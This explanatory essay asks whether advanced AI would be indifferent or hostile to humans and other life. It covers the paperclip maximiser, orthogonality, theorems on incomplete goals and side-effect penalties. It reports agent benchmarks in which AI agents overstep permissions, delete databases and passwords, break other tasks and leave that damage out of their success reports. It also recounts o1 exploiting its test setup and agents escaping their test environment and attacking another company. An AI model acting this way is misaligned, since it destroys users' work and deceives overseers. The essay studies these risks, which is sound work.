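# Indifferent or hostile: how advanced AI might treat humans and the rest of life on Earth

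## Indifference, hostility and care in a machine

Philosophers and computer scientists have argued for more than twenty years about what would follow if someone built a superintelligence, an artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Part of the argument is about whether such a machine would treat humans and the rest of life on Earth with indifference, hostility or care. Researchers more commonly worry about indifference than about the hatred of people that dangerous machines in films usually show. An indifferent machine would have no feelings towards people either way, but could harm them while pursuing a goal that takes no account of them.

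### A test for telling the three apart

Words such as hatred and kindness mix feelings with behaviour, which makes them awkward to apply to a machine. Economists describe values more exactly by asking what a person would give up to get something. The same test works for any agent, meaning anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals. A hostile agent would give up some of what it wants, such as money, time or electricity, to make its victim worse off. A caring agent would do so to spare others harm or to do them some good. An indifferent agent would do so for neither purpose.

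A small formula makes the definitions precise. Suppose an agent ranks outcomes by the score

U = G + wH

where G measures success at the agent's main goal, H measures the welfare of the living things in question, and w is the weight that the agent gives to that welfare. An action that costs c units of G and changes welfare by ΔH raises the score only if wΔH is greater than c. Care means that w is above zero, and hostility means that w is below zero. Indifference means that w is exactly zero, so that no change in welfare, however large, is worth even the smallest cost.

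Suppose someone is building a dam. One anthill is in the valley that the reservoir will flood, and another is on a hillside that will stay dry. Moving the valley anthill would cost $20 in labour, and so would destroying the hillside one. A caring builder values a colony's survival at $50, and a hostile builder values its destruction at $50.

| Builder | Weight on the ants | Anthill in the valley | Anthill on the hillside |
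|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | Above zero | Moves it | Leaves it alone |
| Indifferent | Zero | Lets it flood | Leaves it alone |
| Hostile | Below zero | Lets it flood | Destroys it |

Seeing how a builder treats only one of the anthills is not enough to tell whether the builder is indifferent, hostile or caring. The indifferent builder floods the anthill in the valley, as the hostile one would, and leaves the one on the hillside alone, as the caring one would. The price of saving the ants also matters, since even the caring builder would flood the ants in the valley if the only way to save them were to redesign the dam for $2 million.

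The test also has to exclude how useful people are to the agent. An agent may protect people because it needs them, or attack them because they are in its way, and neither shows how much weight it gives to their welfare. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an AI whose final goal, the thing it wants for its own sake, is to calculate the decimals of pi. Such a machine would give no weight to human welfare, but it might cooperate with people for as long as cooperation produced more decimals. Bostrom writes that "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn" once it expected more decimals from destroying the human species.

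The formula is a simplification. Bostrom (2003) points out in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that human beings have competing drives and ideals and often no identifiable top goal. The same could be true of an AI. The test still applies to such an agent, because it depends only on which trades the agent would accept.

### Why the attitudes need no feelings

Hostility in a machine can be no more than a negative weight in a calculation. A chess program rates a position more highly the worse the opponent stands, and it will sacrifice a pawn to worsen the opponent's position further, but nobody supposes that it bears a grudge. Care can likewise be a positive weight, or a steady pattern in what a system chooses. Indifference is only the absence of such a weight or pattern. Whether a machine could be conscious is a separate question, which Bostrom left open in 2003 when he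 wrote of the inner conscious life of an artificial intellect "if it has one".

Human motives are a poor guide to how an AI would treat people. Bostrom's 2012 paper borrows an illustration from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Old science-fiction magazines sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist had treated attractiveness as a property of the woman, but it depends on the viewer's mind, and a giant insect would not have a mind that found her attractive. Bostrom thinks an AI could be less like people than even an alien would be, because the alien would have evolved. The alien would probably care about food, injury and offspring, and it might resent free-riders if it came from a social species. An AI need not care about any of these things, "not even to the slightest degree", so there is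 no reason to assume that it would resent or pity its makers.

Bostrom dislikes the phrase "AI drives" for the same reason. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro used it for tendencies that an AI would show unless something counteracted them, but "drive" suggests an inner urge. Most adults file tax returns, and no one would say they have a drive to do it.

Nature can harm people without malice. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from the series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, connects Yudkowsky's outlook with what the film-maker Werner Herzog called the "overwhelming indifference of Nature". But an optimiser, a system that searches for the actions that score highest by some objective, differs from a flood because its search may well find uses for the people in its path.

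### Three routes to harm

An agent can come to do harm in three ways, and its attitude does not determine which. For example, a dam builder who is completely indifferent to ants can harm them in all three.

The simplest case is the side effect, a change that an agent causes but neither aims at nor uses as a means. If the water behind a dam rises and drowns an ant colony, the drowning is a side effect, because the builder would have put up the same dam in a valley without ants.

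An agent can also take what its victim needs. The builder wants clay for the embankment and digs it out of the slope where the colony lives. The ants need that clay too, and they and the builder can't both have it. If the ants' bodies made good building material, the builder would use those as well.

Finally, an agent can remove an obstacle. Suppose that ants tunnel into the finished embankment and water starts to seep through, so the builder lays poison. Now the builder intends the ants to die, spends money on killing them and may continue until none are left. The colony would find this hard to tell from hatred. By the willingness-to-pay test, the builder is still indifferent to the ants, because the builder is paying for a sound embankment and would not use the poison if the ants moved away on their own.

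Each kind of harm to the ants would stop under different conditions. The flooding stops if the builder finds a better valley, the digging stops if another slope has cheaper clay, and the poisoning stops if the ants can no longer reach the embankment. A hostile builder would look for another way to kill them in each case.

### The paperclips, the atoms and the anthill

Three images carried this idea to a wide public, and they do not all picture the same route.

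The paperclip example appears in Bostrom's 2003 paper, where he argues that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. A superintelligence might have some arbitrary sole goal, "such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and would resist any attempt to change it. Later in the paper, Bostrom describes how this could happen if well-meaning programmers made a serious mistake in designing the goal system. The machine would turn first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The factories would take what people need, and the machine could remove people who tried to change its goal.

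Yudkowsky had mentioned an AI devoted to making paperclips on the Extropians mailing list in March 2003, a few months before Bostrom presented the paper at a conference. It is unsettled who thought of the example first. Yudkowsky's email counted the paperclip-maker among "hostile" AIs, which shows how loosely people used the word at the time. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, an early design document that Bostrom's paper cites, had separate words for the "uncaring", the "hostile" and the "malevolent". The broader label "Unfriendly" later blurred the distinction again. LessWrong Wiki's *Unfriendly artificial intelligence* applies it to any general AI that is capable of great harm and whose goals make harm useful, whether or not those goals are antagonistic to humanity's.

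Yudkowsky later gave an exact definition in *Paperclip maximizer*, which describes an agent whose score is the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. Of two actions, it always prefers the one it expects to lead to more paperclips. People appear nowhere in the score, so w is zero. Yudkowsky wrote that leaving a person alive "represents an opportunity cost and a number of foregone paperclips", in a list of claims that the economist Bryan Caplan printed and answered on the blog EconLog in 2016. This restates the willingness-to-pay test, since letting someone live would mean fewer paperclips and the machine has no reason to accept fewer.

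Bostrom and Yudkowsky drew different lessons from the example. In Bostrom's version, the programmers give the machine a bad goal. According to a historical note in a wiki entry also titled *Paperclip maximizer*, Yudkowsky meant a case in which people give the AI some other goal and its internal processes settle on one that looks arbitrary to them. Designers can try to fix a bad instruction by writing a better one that mentions people, but better wording may not help if the machine's real goal forms inside it and departs from the instruction.

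The best-known sentence on the subject comes from *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a chapter in the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. It says that "the AI does not hate you, nor does it love you," but that people are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". The sentence had already circulated in a draft dated 31 August 2006 (Yudkowsky, 2006). In context, it is less general than it sounds when quoted alone. Yudkowsky was discussing an AI with molecular nanotechnology, which builds things atom by atom, and supposed that this AI could rearrange all the matter in the solar system. Doing so would be fatal unless the AI took into account the effect on "biology and people". The sentence therefore describes the most extreme case of taking resources, in which the AI uses the matter in people's bodies.

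Stephen Hawking used ants to explain how AI could harm people without malice. He made the comparison in a 2015 question-and-answer session on Reddit, reprinted in Tegmark (2015), *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. A teacher of AI had asked about a recurring class discussion, "The Terminator Conversation", in which the teacher argued that AI software has no motives or evil morality and merely optimises a function that people wrote. Hawking largely agreed, writing, "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." He added that hardly anyone steps on ants out of malice, but a person in charge of a hydroelectric project will flood an anthill that lies in the way, and "too bad for the ants". Hawking used the comparison again in his last published writing, according to the World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018). The physicist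 Max Tegmark told a journalist nearly the same story in Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*. Hawking sat on the scientific advisory board of the Future of Life Institute, which published Tegmark's reprint, and it is not clear which of them told the story first.

In Hawking's anthill example, the ants' deaths are purely a side effect. In another answer from the same session, Hawking also described the taking of resources, saying that an AI that gathered resources as a step towards some other goal could cause trouble for "humans whose resources get taken away". The anthill illustrates indifference only loosely. Many people would be slightly reluctant to drown the ants, and an engineer who would spend even one minute to save them is not indifferent by the definition used here. "Too bad for the ants" fits a builder who does not care at all and one who cares a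 little but finds saving them too much trouble equally well.

### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and a system can apply that skill to any end. The thesis is a reply to the objection that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be wise enough to be kind.

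The thesis fits David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire, but Bostrom argues that it does not depend on that view. Even if there are objective moral facts, and everyone who fully grasps them feels moved to follow them, a machine could be an excellent planner and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them. Someone who thinks real intelligence includes moral insight could call such a machine unintelligent, but it would be just as able to carry out its plans.

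Bostrom allows some exceptions to the thesis. A very simple system may have no room for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. A larger limit is that the thesis only covers what is possible. A superintelligence could care deeply about people, hate them or ignore them, and the thesis doesn't establish which is likely. Bostrom also claims that a machine with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to build than one with humanlike values. There is some logic in this, since care and hostility both require a goal that refers to people, while indifference only requires a goal that leaves them out. But how easy a goal is to build in depends on the method, and Bostrom was writing before companies built their leading AI systems by training them on enormous amounts of human writing.

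Caplan accepted that AIs are not "automatically nice" and that a machine could harm people without hating them, because very different goals make the same resources useful. He still called the first point a flimsy reason to worry, since no creature, group or species is automatically nice. He thought the argument needed a further premise, that AIs have a real chance of being dangerously un-nice. He found that plausible, but only because governments would build such machines on purpose. Yudkowsky replied in the comments by asking which of three claims Caplan believed: that a paperclip maximiser smarter than people would not be dangerous, that paperclip maximisers would never become much smarter than people, or that nobody would build one by accident. The orthogonality thesis gives a reason not to assume that intelligence brings kindness, but it does not settle any of these questions.

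### People and the rest of the biosphere

The biosphere is all living things on Earth and the conditions that sustain them, such as breathable air, liquid water and tolerable temperatures. People are part of it and cannot at present live without it, so a machine that wrecked the biosphere would very probably kill them too. But a machine might kill every human with a disease that infects no other species and leave the forests and oceans intact. Or it might care only about people, house them comfortably in sealed cities and use the rest of the planet for industry.

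In the formula, human welfare and the welfare of other creatures have separate weights, and neither determines the other. Bostrom treated the two as separate claims in 2003, proposing that all humans "and probably many other sentient creatures" should share in a superintelligence's generosity, and leaving how to divide it between them for further thought. Nate Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us* (2023), considers the two together by assuming an AI that is indifferent both to humanity and to sentient life in general.

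People and other species also face different risks. People can switch an AI off, fight it or build rivals to it, so even an indifferent AI might have a reason to remove them. Other species, such as beetles and oak trees, pose no such threat and are exposed mainly to side effects and to the loss of the land, water and energy they live on.

Damage to other life can mean suffering or death for animals that can feel, the extinction of species, or the breakdown of living systems such as reefs and forests. One of these can happen without another. For example, a machine could preserve every species in a small reserve and still kill most of the animals now alive.

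## How an optimiser damages what its goal leaves out

Any optimiser, even a simple program that controls the pumps in a factory, can do harm through indifference if its goal leaves out something that depends on the resources it uses.

If a system adjusts many variables to get the best score, but the score depends on only some of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", as the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad for them. Russell compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for but not what he wanted.

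Russell was replying to *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), an essay in which the computer scientist and musician Jaron Lanier compared fears of AI to a religion. Lanier thought the danger lay in devices that can act on the physical world, such as cheap assassination drones, whoever or whatever controls them. The pattern Russell described can occur in any system that has a score and the means to raise it, even if the system has no weapon and nothing like a mind.

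### The river and the fish

Suppose a plant takes water from a river that supplies 100 units a day. If the plant draws x units, it makes 10√x units of product, so each extra unit of water adds less than the one before. The first makes 10 units of product, and the hundredth adds only half a unit. Fish live downstream in whatever water remains. A computer controls the pumps and is scored on the plant's output.

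The computer draws all 100 units and the fish die. Leaving one unit in the river would lower output from 100 to 99.5. The fish have a weight of zero in the score, so the computer takes that last unit too. (A small positive weight on the fish might change the decision, since the last units of water are worth so little to the plant.)

### A theorem about incomplete goals

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version of this result. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world, such as output and fish, and a robot has a score that counts only some of them. The model makes four main assumptions:

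- More of any feature is better for the person, and more of any counted feature raises the robot's score.
- One limit applies to all the features together. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write it as C(s) ≤ 0, where s is the state of the world and C goes up whenever any feature does.
- Each feature has a lowest possible value.
- The robot keeps improving its score until it gets as close as it can to the highest score possible.

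Under these assumptions, if the world settles into a final state, every feature missing from the score ends at its lowest possible value. To see why, suppose some water for the fish remained at the end. The robot could take a little of it, which would free room under the limit, and use that room to raise a feature that is in the score. The score would go up, so the world could not yet have reached its final state.

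This may not matter much to the person if the lowest possible value is tolerable. A second theorem gives the conditions under which the result must be bad. For any level of welfare, however low, the robot will eventually push the person below it if a missing feature can fall far enough. This is true of every incomplete score if, and only if, the possible states at or above any given level of welfare form a compact set. Loosely, that means that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse. Diminishing returns are enough to meet this condition, given some technical assumptions. As a feature grows, the benefit to the person of each further increase, relative to the room it takes up, must shrink towards zero.

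Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of these four quantities can add up to at most 100. If the system treats all four equally, each reaches 5 and the total is 20. If the score counts only revenue and engagement, those two rise to about 7.1 each, the other two fall to zero, the lowest value allowed, and the total is about 14.1. In the simulation, the total first rose as the system optimised its incomplete score, then levelled off and fell. The same thing happened whichever two quantities the score counted.

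The result depends on the assumption of a shared limit. The proof swaps a little of one feature for a little of another, which is possible only because less of one leaves room for more of the other. If the fish lived in a different river, harming them would free nothing for the plant, and the proof would fail at that step. In the real world, only some things share a limit, and the theorem applies only to those.

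The theorem also assumes that the robot optimises as far as it can. A weak optimiser, or one that stops early, can do more good than harm with the same incomplete score, as the recommender did at first. For this reason, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the theorem among work on limiting how hard a system optimises. Whether welfare can become arbitrarily low also depends on how far a feature can fall. The river cannot hold fewer than zero fish, so people can lose at most what the fish were worth to them.

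### When the omitted thing comes to no harm

The plant may leave water in the river even though its goal doesn't include the fish, because its pumps are too small to take all the water or because the law reserves some of it.

| The plant's aim | Water drawn | Output | Water left for the fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest output | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Highest output, with pumps that can move only 49 units | 49 | 70 | 51 |
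| Highest output, with 36 units reserved by law | 64 | 80 | 36 |
| Output of exactly 80 | 64 | 80 | 36 |

A limit like this protects the fish only while it lasts. If the computer can order bigger pumps, it has a reason to do so, because the small ones left 51 units behind.

Pursuing a goal can even benefit things the goal leaves out. A brewery that needs clean water may pay to protect the marsh that filters it, which helps the marsh's fish and birds even if nobody at the brewery thinks about them. The protection ends when a mechanical filter becomes cheaper. The benefit can also be a side effect, as in Florida, where manatees gather in winter in the warm water that power plants discharge. They lose that refuge if a plant closes.

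In the table's last row, the plant's goal is a particular amount of output rather than the maximum. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for AI safety researchers), uses a similar case to question Russell's claim. An AI that wants as many widgets as possible would gain from taking over the world, but one that wants exactly 15 can apparently run an efficient factory and leave everything else alone.

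The post goes on to explain why a modest target may not be safe either. Suppose that the computer at the river loses points according to the square of the distance between actual output v and the target of 80. Its expected score is then

E[−(v − 80)²] = −var(v) − (E[v] − 80)²

where E stands for the average and var(v), the variance, measures how much output fluctuates. Hitting 80 on average takes care of only the second term. If output is 70 in half the months and 90 in the others, the average is right but the expected score is −100. A reservoir that narrows the swings to 79 and 81 would raise the score to −1, so the computer has a reason to dam the river. After that it could raise its score slightly more by guarding the dam, buying spare pumps and removing anyone who might interfere.

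These later steps improve the score less and less, and a designer could discourage them by making the score penalise the resources they use. But if the score measures only steady output, the system would take any amount of other people's water for even a tiny improvement. A modest target therefore greatly reduces the harm from a weak system, which can do little to reduce fluctuations, but gives less protection against a system that could control almost everything around it.

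### Why random change is usually bad for living things

An optimiser also alters things it has no use for. The plant may warm the river, make it saltier or stir up mud, and the optimiser has no reason to choose changes that suit the fish. The changes are random with respect to what the fish need, and random change usually harms anything that needs narrow conditions.

Suppose a fish needs five conditions, such as temperature, acidity and oxygen, to stay within certain ranges, and each range covers a fifth of the values that industry might produce. If each condition took a random value independently of the others, the chance that all five would suit the fish would be (1/5)⁵, or 1 in 3,125. For a species with ten such needs, the chance would be about 1 in 10 million.

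The argument is much weaker for small changes. The statistician Ronald Fisher made a similar point about mutations in 1930 by comparing an organism to a microscope nearly in focus. A tiny random turn of the focusing screw has about an even chance of sharpening the image, but a large one almost always blurs it. Likewise, a slightly warmer river will help some species and hurt others. Real conditions also tend to change together, and many bacteria can live in a far wider range of conditions than a trout can. So the argument supports the claim that large, careless changes would kill most complex life in the places they reach, but we can conclude little from it about a machine that changes its surroundings only slightly.

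### Penalties for side effects

Researchers have tried to prevent this kind of damage without listing everything that people value. The common idea is to lower a system's score if it changes the world too much. In 2017 Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed comparing the probable state of the world with what it would have been if the AI had never existed, and penalising large differences.

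In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, a method that penalises an agent for making states of the world harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. The agent gets a large penalty for breaking a vase, because it can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole, but only a small one for moving the vase, because it can move it back.

Alexander Turner and colleagues later proposed attainable utility preservation, which measures the agent's ability to achieve other goals. In a simplified form, the agent's new score for taking action a in state s is

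R(s, a) − λ × average of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

R is the ordinary score, and Qᵢ is how well the agent could later achieve some other goal i. The penalty is the average change in these abilities compared with doing nothing, and λ sets its weight. A computer that drained the river would lose the ability to irrigate fields, float boats or raise fish, so it would receive a large penalty even if its instructions didn't mention fish. In small simulated worlds, the method prevented some side effects even with randomly chosen other goals.

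It is hard to choose what a penalty for side effects should compare the agent's actions with. Krakovna and colleagues showed this with a vase on a conveyor belt that will fall off the end and break. The agent earns points for taking the vase off the belt. If the penalty compares the world with what would have happened without the agent, the saved vase counts as a side effect, so the agent collects its points and then puts the vase back on the belt to break. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removes this incentive, but Armstrong pointed out that an agent could still avoid the penalty by building a second machine to make the changes, while its own abilities stayed almost the same.

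In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a perfect penalty would make the robot keep exactly constant every feature its goal leaves out, so any gain in its score would also be a gain for the person. They note that it is hard to make a robot do this for a large and unknown set of features. People can also keep revising the robot's goal as they see the results. In the model, this works if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and never interferes with the revisions. If the robot may destroy things for almost no gain, the only safe choice in the model is to switch it off at once.

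### Unrequested damage by AI agents

Companies now sell agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them run commands, edit files and send messages. Some have done serious damage while carrying out ordinary tasks. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent from the software company Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records in 2025. In 2026 an agent in the coding tool Cursor erased the live database and backups of a company called PocketOS, disrupting the car-rental businesses that relied on it. The deletion took nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026). *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the agent was reportedly supposed to be working in a separate test environment.

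News stories seldom show why the damage happened. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes an agent that mishandled a kind of link between folders. An agent that cared deeply about the files could have made the same mistake. News stories also leave out how many similar tasks went well. Controlled tests can help with both problems, because researchers know what the agent was supposed to do and can count the failures.

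An AI agent can finish a task correctly and still do damage. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a request to add the contents of one file to another, using a script that could be run again without adding them twice. The agent met this requirement by emptying the first file, which nobody had asked it to change. Four agents, including ones based on GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, completed 95.1% of 150 such tasks. In 58.2% of all runs, they completed the task and also caused the harm the researchers were checking for.

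That figure does not measure how often agents cause harm in normal use. To make the tasks, the researchers had a language model reword harmless requests, up to five times each, until a weaker agent did something harmful. They then chose the best 150 of 1,046 results. The figure does show that requests that lead weaker agents to cause harm often lead stronger ones to do so too.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) found lower rates in office work. The researchers tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and the models made a change the user had not authorised in 15.2% of 2,211 runs. Many of these changes were guesses. When a request could refer to two different emails, for example, the models acted without asking in 38.8% of runs, although they had been instructed to ask. On tasks with clear instructions, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised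 change. The researchers counted broken permissions rather than harm, so an extra comment on an internal ticket counted even if nobody would have minded it.

Ji and colleagues tested whether agents are more careful when a mistake would do more damage. They wrote 32 versions of each of 69 software maintenance tasks (2,208 prompts), varying how clearly each one stated the action, the target and the possible consequences. Five combinations of model and software changed the wrong thing or went too far in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. Vague descriptions of the target led to many more mistakes about what to change. But the agents were barely less likely to act when there were signs that an error would spread widely and be hard to undo. This is how an agent indifferent to the damage would behave, but an agent that missed the signs would behave the same way.

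### Agents that need what another task is using

The experiment closest to the river example gives an agent a task that needs something already in use. In *ClashBench*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) built 268 of these conflicts over resources such as disk space, graphics processors, file locks and meeting rooms. They checked that the new task worked when the resource was free, failed while the existing task was using it, and worked again once the existing task released it. The two tasks therefore share a limited resource, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume in their theorem.

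The researchers tested 17 models in three kinds of agent software. In 44.5% of runs, the agent finished its own task and left the existing one broken. One agent, asked to train a model, shut down a program that was using the only available graphics processor. Another cancelled a team's regular meeting to get its room for a client. Both reported success without mentioning what they had done to the earlier task. In 31.9% of the runs where an agent deliberately interfered and succeeded, its final report mentioned neither the conflict nor the interference.

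The rate was 54.5% when the existing task held a lock or a reservation, but 13.9% when the two tasks could share a resource and both run more slowly. This is roughly what we would expect from an indifferent agent, which has less reason to break anything when it can get what it needs by sharing. The benchmark has no case like the anthill on the hillside, which only a hostile builder would destroy. Xie and colleagues describe their benchmark as a stress test, not an estimate of how often such incidents happen.

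### Whether language models understand what is left unsaid

Many people would reply that the river example is out of date. A pump controller has no information about fish, but a language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing that people want their databases, backups and fish to survive, so nobody has to write that into the instructions.

The tests give this reply some support. When office requests were clear, models mostly stayed within them, though no score in those tests listed everything the models were supposed to leave alone. Models also respond to explicit limits. Qu and colleagues gave the agent Claude Code two versions of the same requests, which differed only in whether they stated what the agent had permission to do. Claude Code overstepped in none of the paired scenarios with the statement and in 17.1% of them without it. The agent could evidently do the tasks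 without overstepping, but it did not always work out the limits by itself. In one scenario, a user asked for a quick tidy-up of a folder that held some rubbish and the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of four agents deleted the passwords. *SNARE* (2026), which used scenarios designed to provoke overstepping, found it in 19.51% of benign tasks.

Understanding something is also different from giving it weight. Xie and colleagues had another model read the agents' records, and found that the agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7% of runs. They deliberately interfered with the existing task in 68.5% of those runs, compared with 36.1% of the other runs. This shows that much of the damage was not due to ignorance. Recognising the conflict did not itself make the agents more destructive, since an agent usually has to find an obstacle before it can remove it.

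In the same experiment, the researchers added a sentence asking agents to avoid affecting existing work. The request changed how agents handled conflicts far more than whether they recognised them. They recognised conflicts only about 1 percentage point more often, but acted on their own about 7 points less often. Even with the request, agents finished their own task and broke the existing one in 38.2% of runs.

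This doesn't prove that the agents give other people's work no weight. An agent that gave it no weight and had no other reason for restraint would have interfered almost every time doing so helped it, but these agents sometimes stopped and left the decision to the user. Some may have assumed they had permission because they were technically able to stop other programs and could not tell who owned them. Deleting a lock file is also often right when the program that made it has crashed. Finally, the agents damaged files, bookings and running programs, so the results are only indirect evidence of how a more powerful system would treat living things.

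The software around a model also affects how often it oversteps. Qu and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on which agent software it ran in. The lowest rates came from OpenHands, which tends to ask more before continuing. *Task Success Is Not Enough* reports that a rule requiring agents to confirm their actions first cut unauthorised changes by 52% to 71% for three models, but the share of tasks they completed fell by 13 to 17 percentage points.

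## The argument that an indifferent superintelligence would end human life

When an AI agent breaks a running program to free a graphics processor, people can restart the program and correct the agent. Some researchers argue that a superintelligence with the same disregard would leave nobody alive to correct it. Yudkowsky and Soares made this case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they write that the most likely outcome of a rush to build machines smarter than people is that "the AI consumes the Earth for resources in pursuit of some end".

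### The four premises

The argument has four premises:

1. Some AI gains overwhelming power. It can use the Earth and the sunlight that reaches it however it chooses, and people cannot stop it.
2. The AI does whatever best serves its goals, and more resources would always serve at least one of those goals a little better.
3. The Earth's matter, energy or sunlight would help. It would be worth more to the AI than it costs to collect, and people could not survive losing it.
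4. Nothing inside or outside the AI gives it a reason to hold back.

It follows that the AI takes what people need to live, and they die.

To check this, let g be what the AI would gain by taking the resources, c what it would cost to collect them, and D the welfare that people would lose. As before, w is the weight that the AI gives to human welfare. Taking the resources raises the AI's score if

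g > c + wD

For an indifferent AI, w is zero, so D drops out and the deaths of eight billion people have no effect on the decision. The decision then depends only on whether g is greater than c, and premise 3 states that it is. Premise 1 means the AI can act, and premise 4 rules out any other reason against it. The conclusion holds even if the gain is tiny, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise.

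Premise 4 would be false if a rival AI could punish the theft, if people were useful enough alive, or if the AI valued human life even slightly and valued the gain from the theft even less. Premise 1 is partly a forecast about technology, and some critics doubt that anyone will soon build a machine that powerful.

In his 2023 essay, Soares mostly defended premise 3 by answering a series of hopeful suggestions. One was that the AI might leave the Earth alone and mine asteroids, since the Earth holds so little of the energy in the universe. Soares replied that the AI could mine both, as long as the Earth yielded more energy than it took to collect. The AI could also kill people without touching them, because the Earth would freeze if the AI surrounded the Sun with collectors.

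Another objection was that people have not killed all the cows. Soares answered that people can't yet turn the matter in a cow into something more useful to them. He pointed to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the car arrived, and said that horses without a job survive because some people like having them around. Soares also said that a superintelligence would have a separate motive for killing people, because they might build a second one to compete with it.

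### Why different goals call for the same means

Premise 2 gets some of its support from instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful. Omohundro and Bostrom listed several such means, including staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent and acquiring resources. Russell's example is a robot sent to fetch coffee, which can't fetch it if it is dead. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that had to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and turned the whole planet into computers to do it. (A proof found with the help of AI arrived in November 2026, without any such takeover.)

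AI agents have already shown some of this behaviour. In August 2026, researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research investigated an incident during tests at OpenAI in which some tasks were accidentally impossible to solve honestly. More than 1,200 agents set up an unauthorised message board to coordinate their cheating, and hundreds broke out of their test environment and attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said the agents also worked hard to get better internet infrastructure, often on the grounds that it might be generally helpful. Nobody had told them to acquire any of this. But they were still trying to pass particular tests, and the incident doesn't show that they would have kept acquiring things for ever.

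### Goals that can be finished

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) distinguish open-ended goals, such as maximising pleasure, from closed-ended ones, such as having fun tonight. An open-ended goal has no limit in space or time, so premise 2 is true of any AI that has one. An AI with only closed-ended goals might run out of uses for resources and stop.

But even a goal with a clear end point can give an AI reason to gather many resources before it gets there. Minsky's machine needs only one proof, but until it finds one, every extra computer improves its chances. Even afterwards, it might use more computers to check for errors, just as the plant with a fixed output target kept finding ways to reduce fluctuations. So an AI with a bounded goal stops only if at some point it no longer acts on tiny improvements.

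Yudkowsky thinks AI companies will not build systems that stop early, because they train their systems to solve hard problems. One of his examples is OpenAI's o1, released in 2024. In a test of hacking skill, o1 had to break into a program and retrieve hidden text, but the program had failed to start. The model scanned the network and found that a mistake in the setup gave it control over the software running the test. It then started a new copy of the program with a command that printed the text. OpenAI had trained o1 by rewarding chains of reasoning that led to correct answers, which taught it to notice errors, back up and try another way. In Yudkowsky's view, this persistence is part of being good at hard problems, just as defending every pawn is part of being a strong chess program.

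The o1 story shows that training can produce a system that keeps trying until it reaches its goal. Premise 2 requires a system with a goal that it never finishes reaching, but the o1 model's task was over once it had the text. Yudkowsky has further arguments for Premise 2.

One reason to expect hard-working AI is commercial. Yudkowsky writes that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered no one, the company would count it as a failure and build another. Yudkowsky and Soares add in *Can we just make it lazy?* that users do not want a lazy assistant and that companies that make one lose out to competitors. This is a good reason, but the market also rewards some kinds of restraint. For example, a customer who wants a tax return finished wants the AI to stop when it is done.

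Another argument concerns mixtures of goals. Suppose an AI has ten goals, and one nuclear power station provides enough energy to satisfy nine of them completely. The tenth is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. The AI will satisfy the nine and spend everything else it can get on pi. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a person who wants enough oxygen and also wants to improve the world without limit. The need for oxygen is easily met, but the person's desires as a whole never are. If training leaves an AI with a hundred odd preferences, it takes only one like this to make premise 2 true. (One of the easily satisfied preferences could also be for people to go on living, in which case premise 4 would be false.)

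Yudkowsky also argues that an AI with modest aims might build a more ambitious one. A satisficer accepts any plan whose score is good enough, while a maximiser looks for the plan with the highest score. If a satisficer needs a score of 80, building a maximiser to do the work is an acceptable plan, because it would probably score well above 80. Yudkowsky compares the satisficer to a lazy person who can summon genies that are not lazy, since summoning one may take the least effort.

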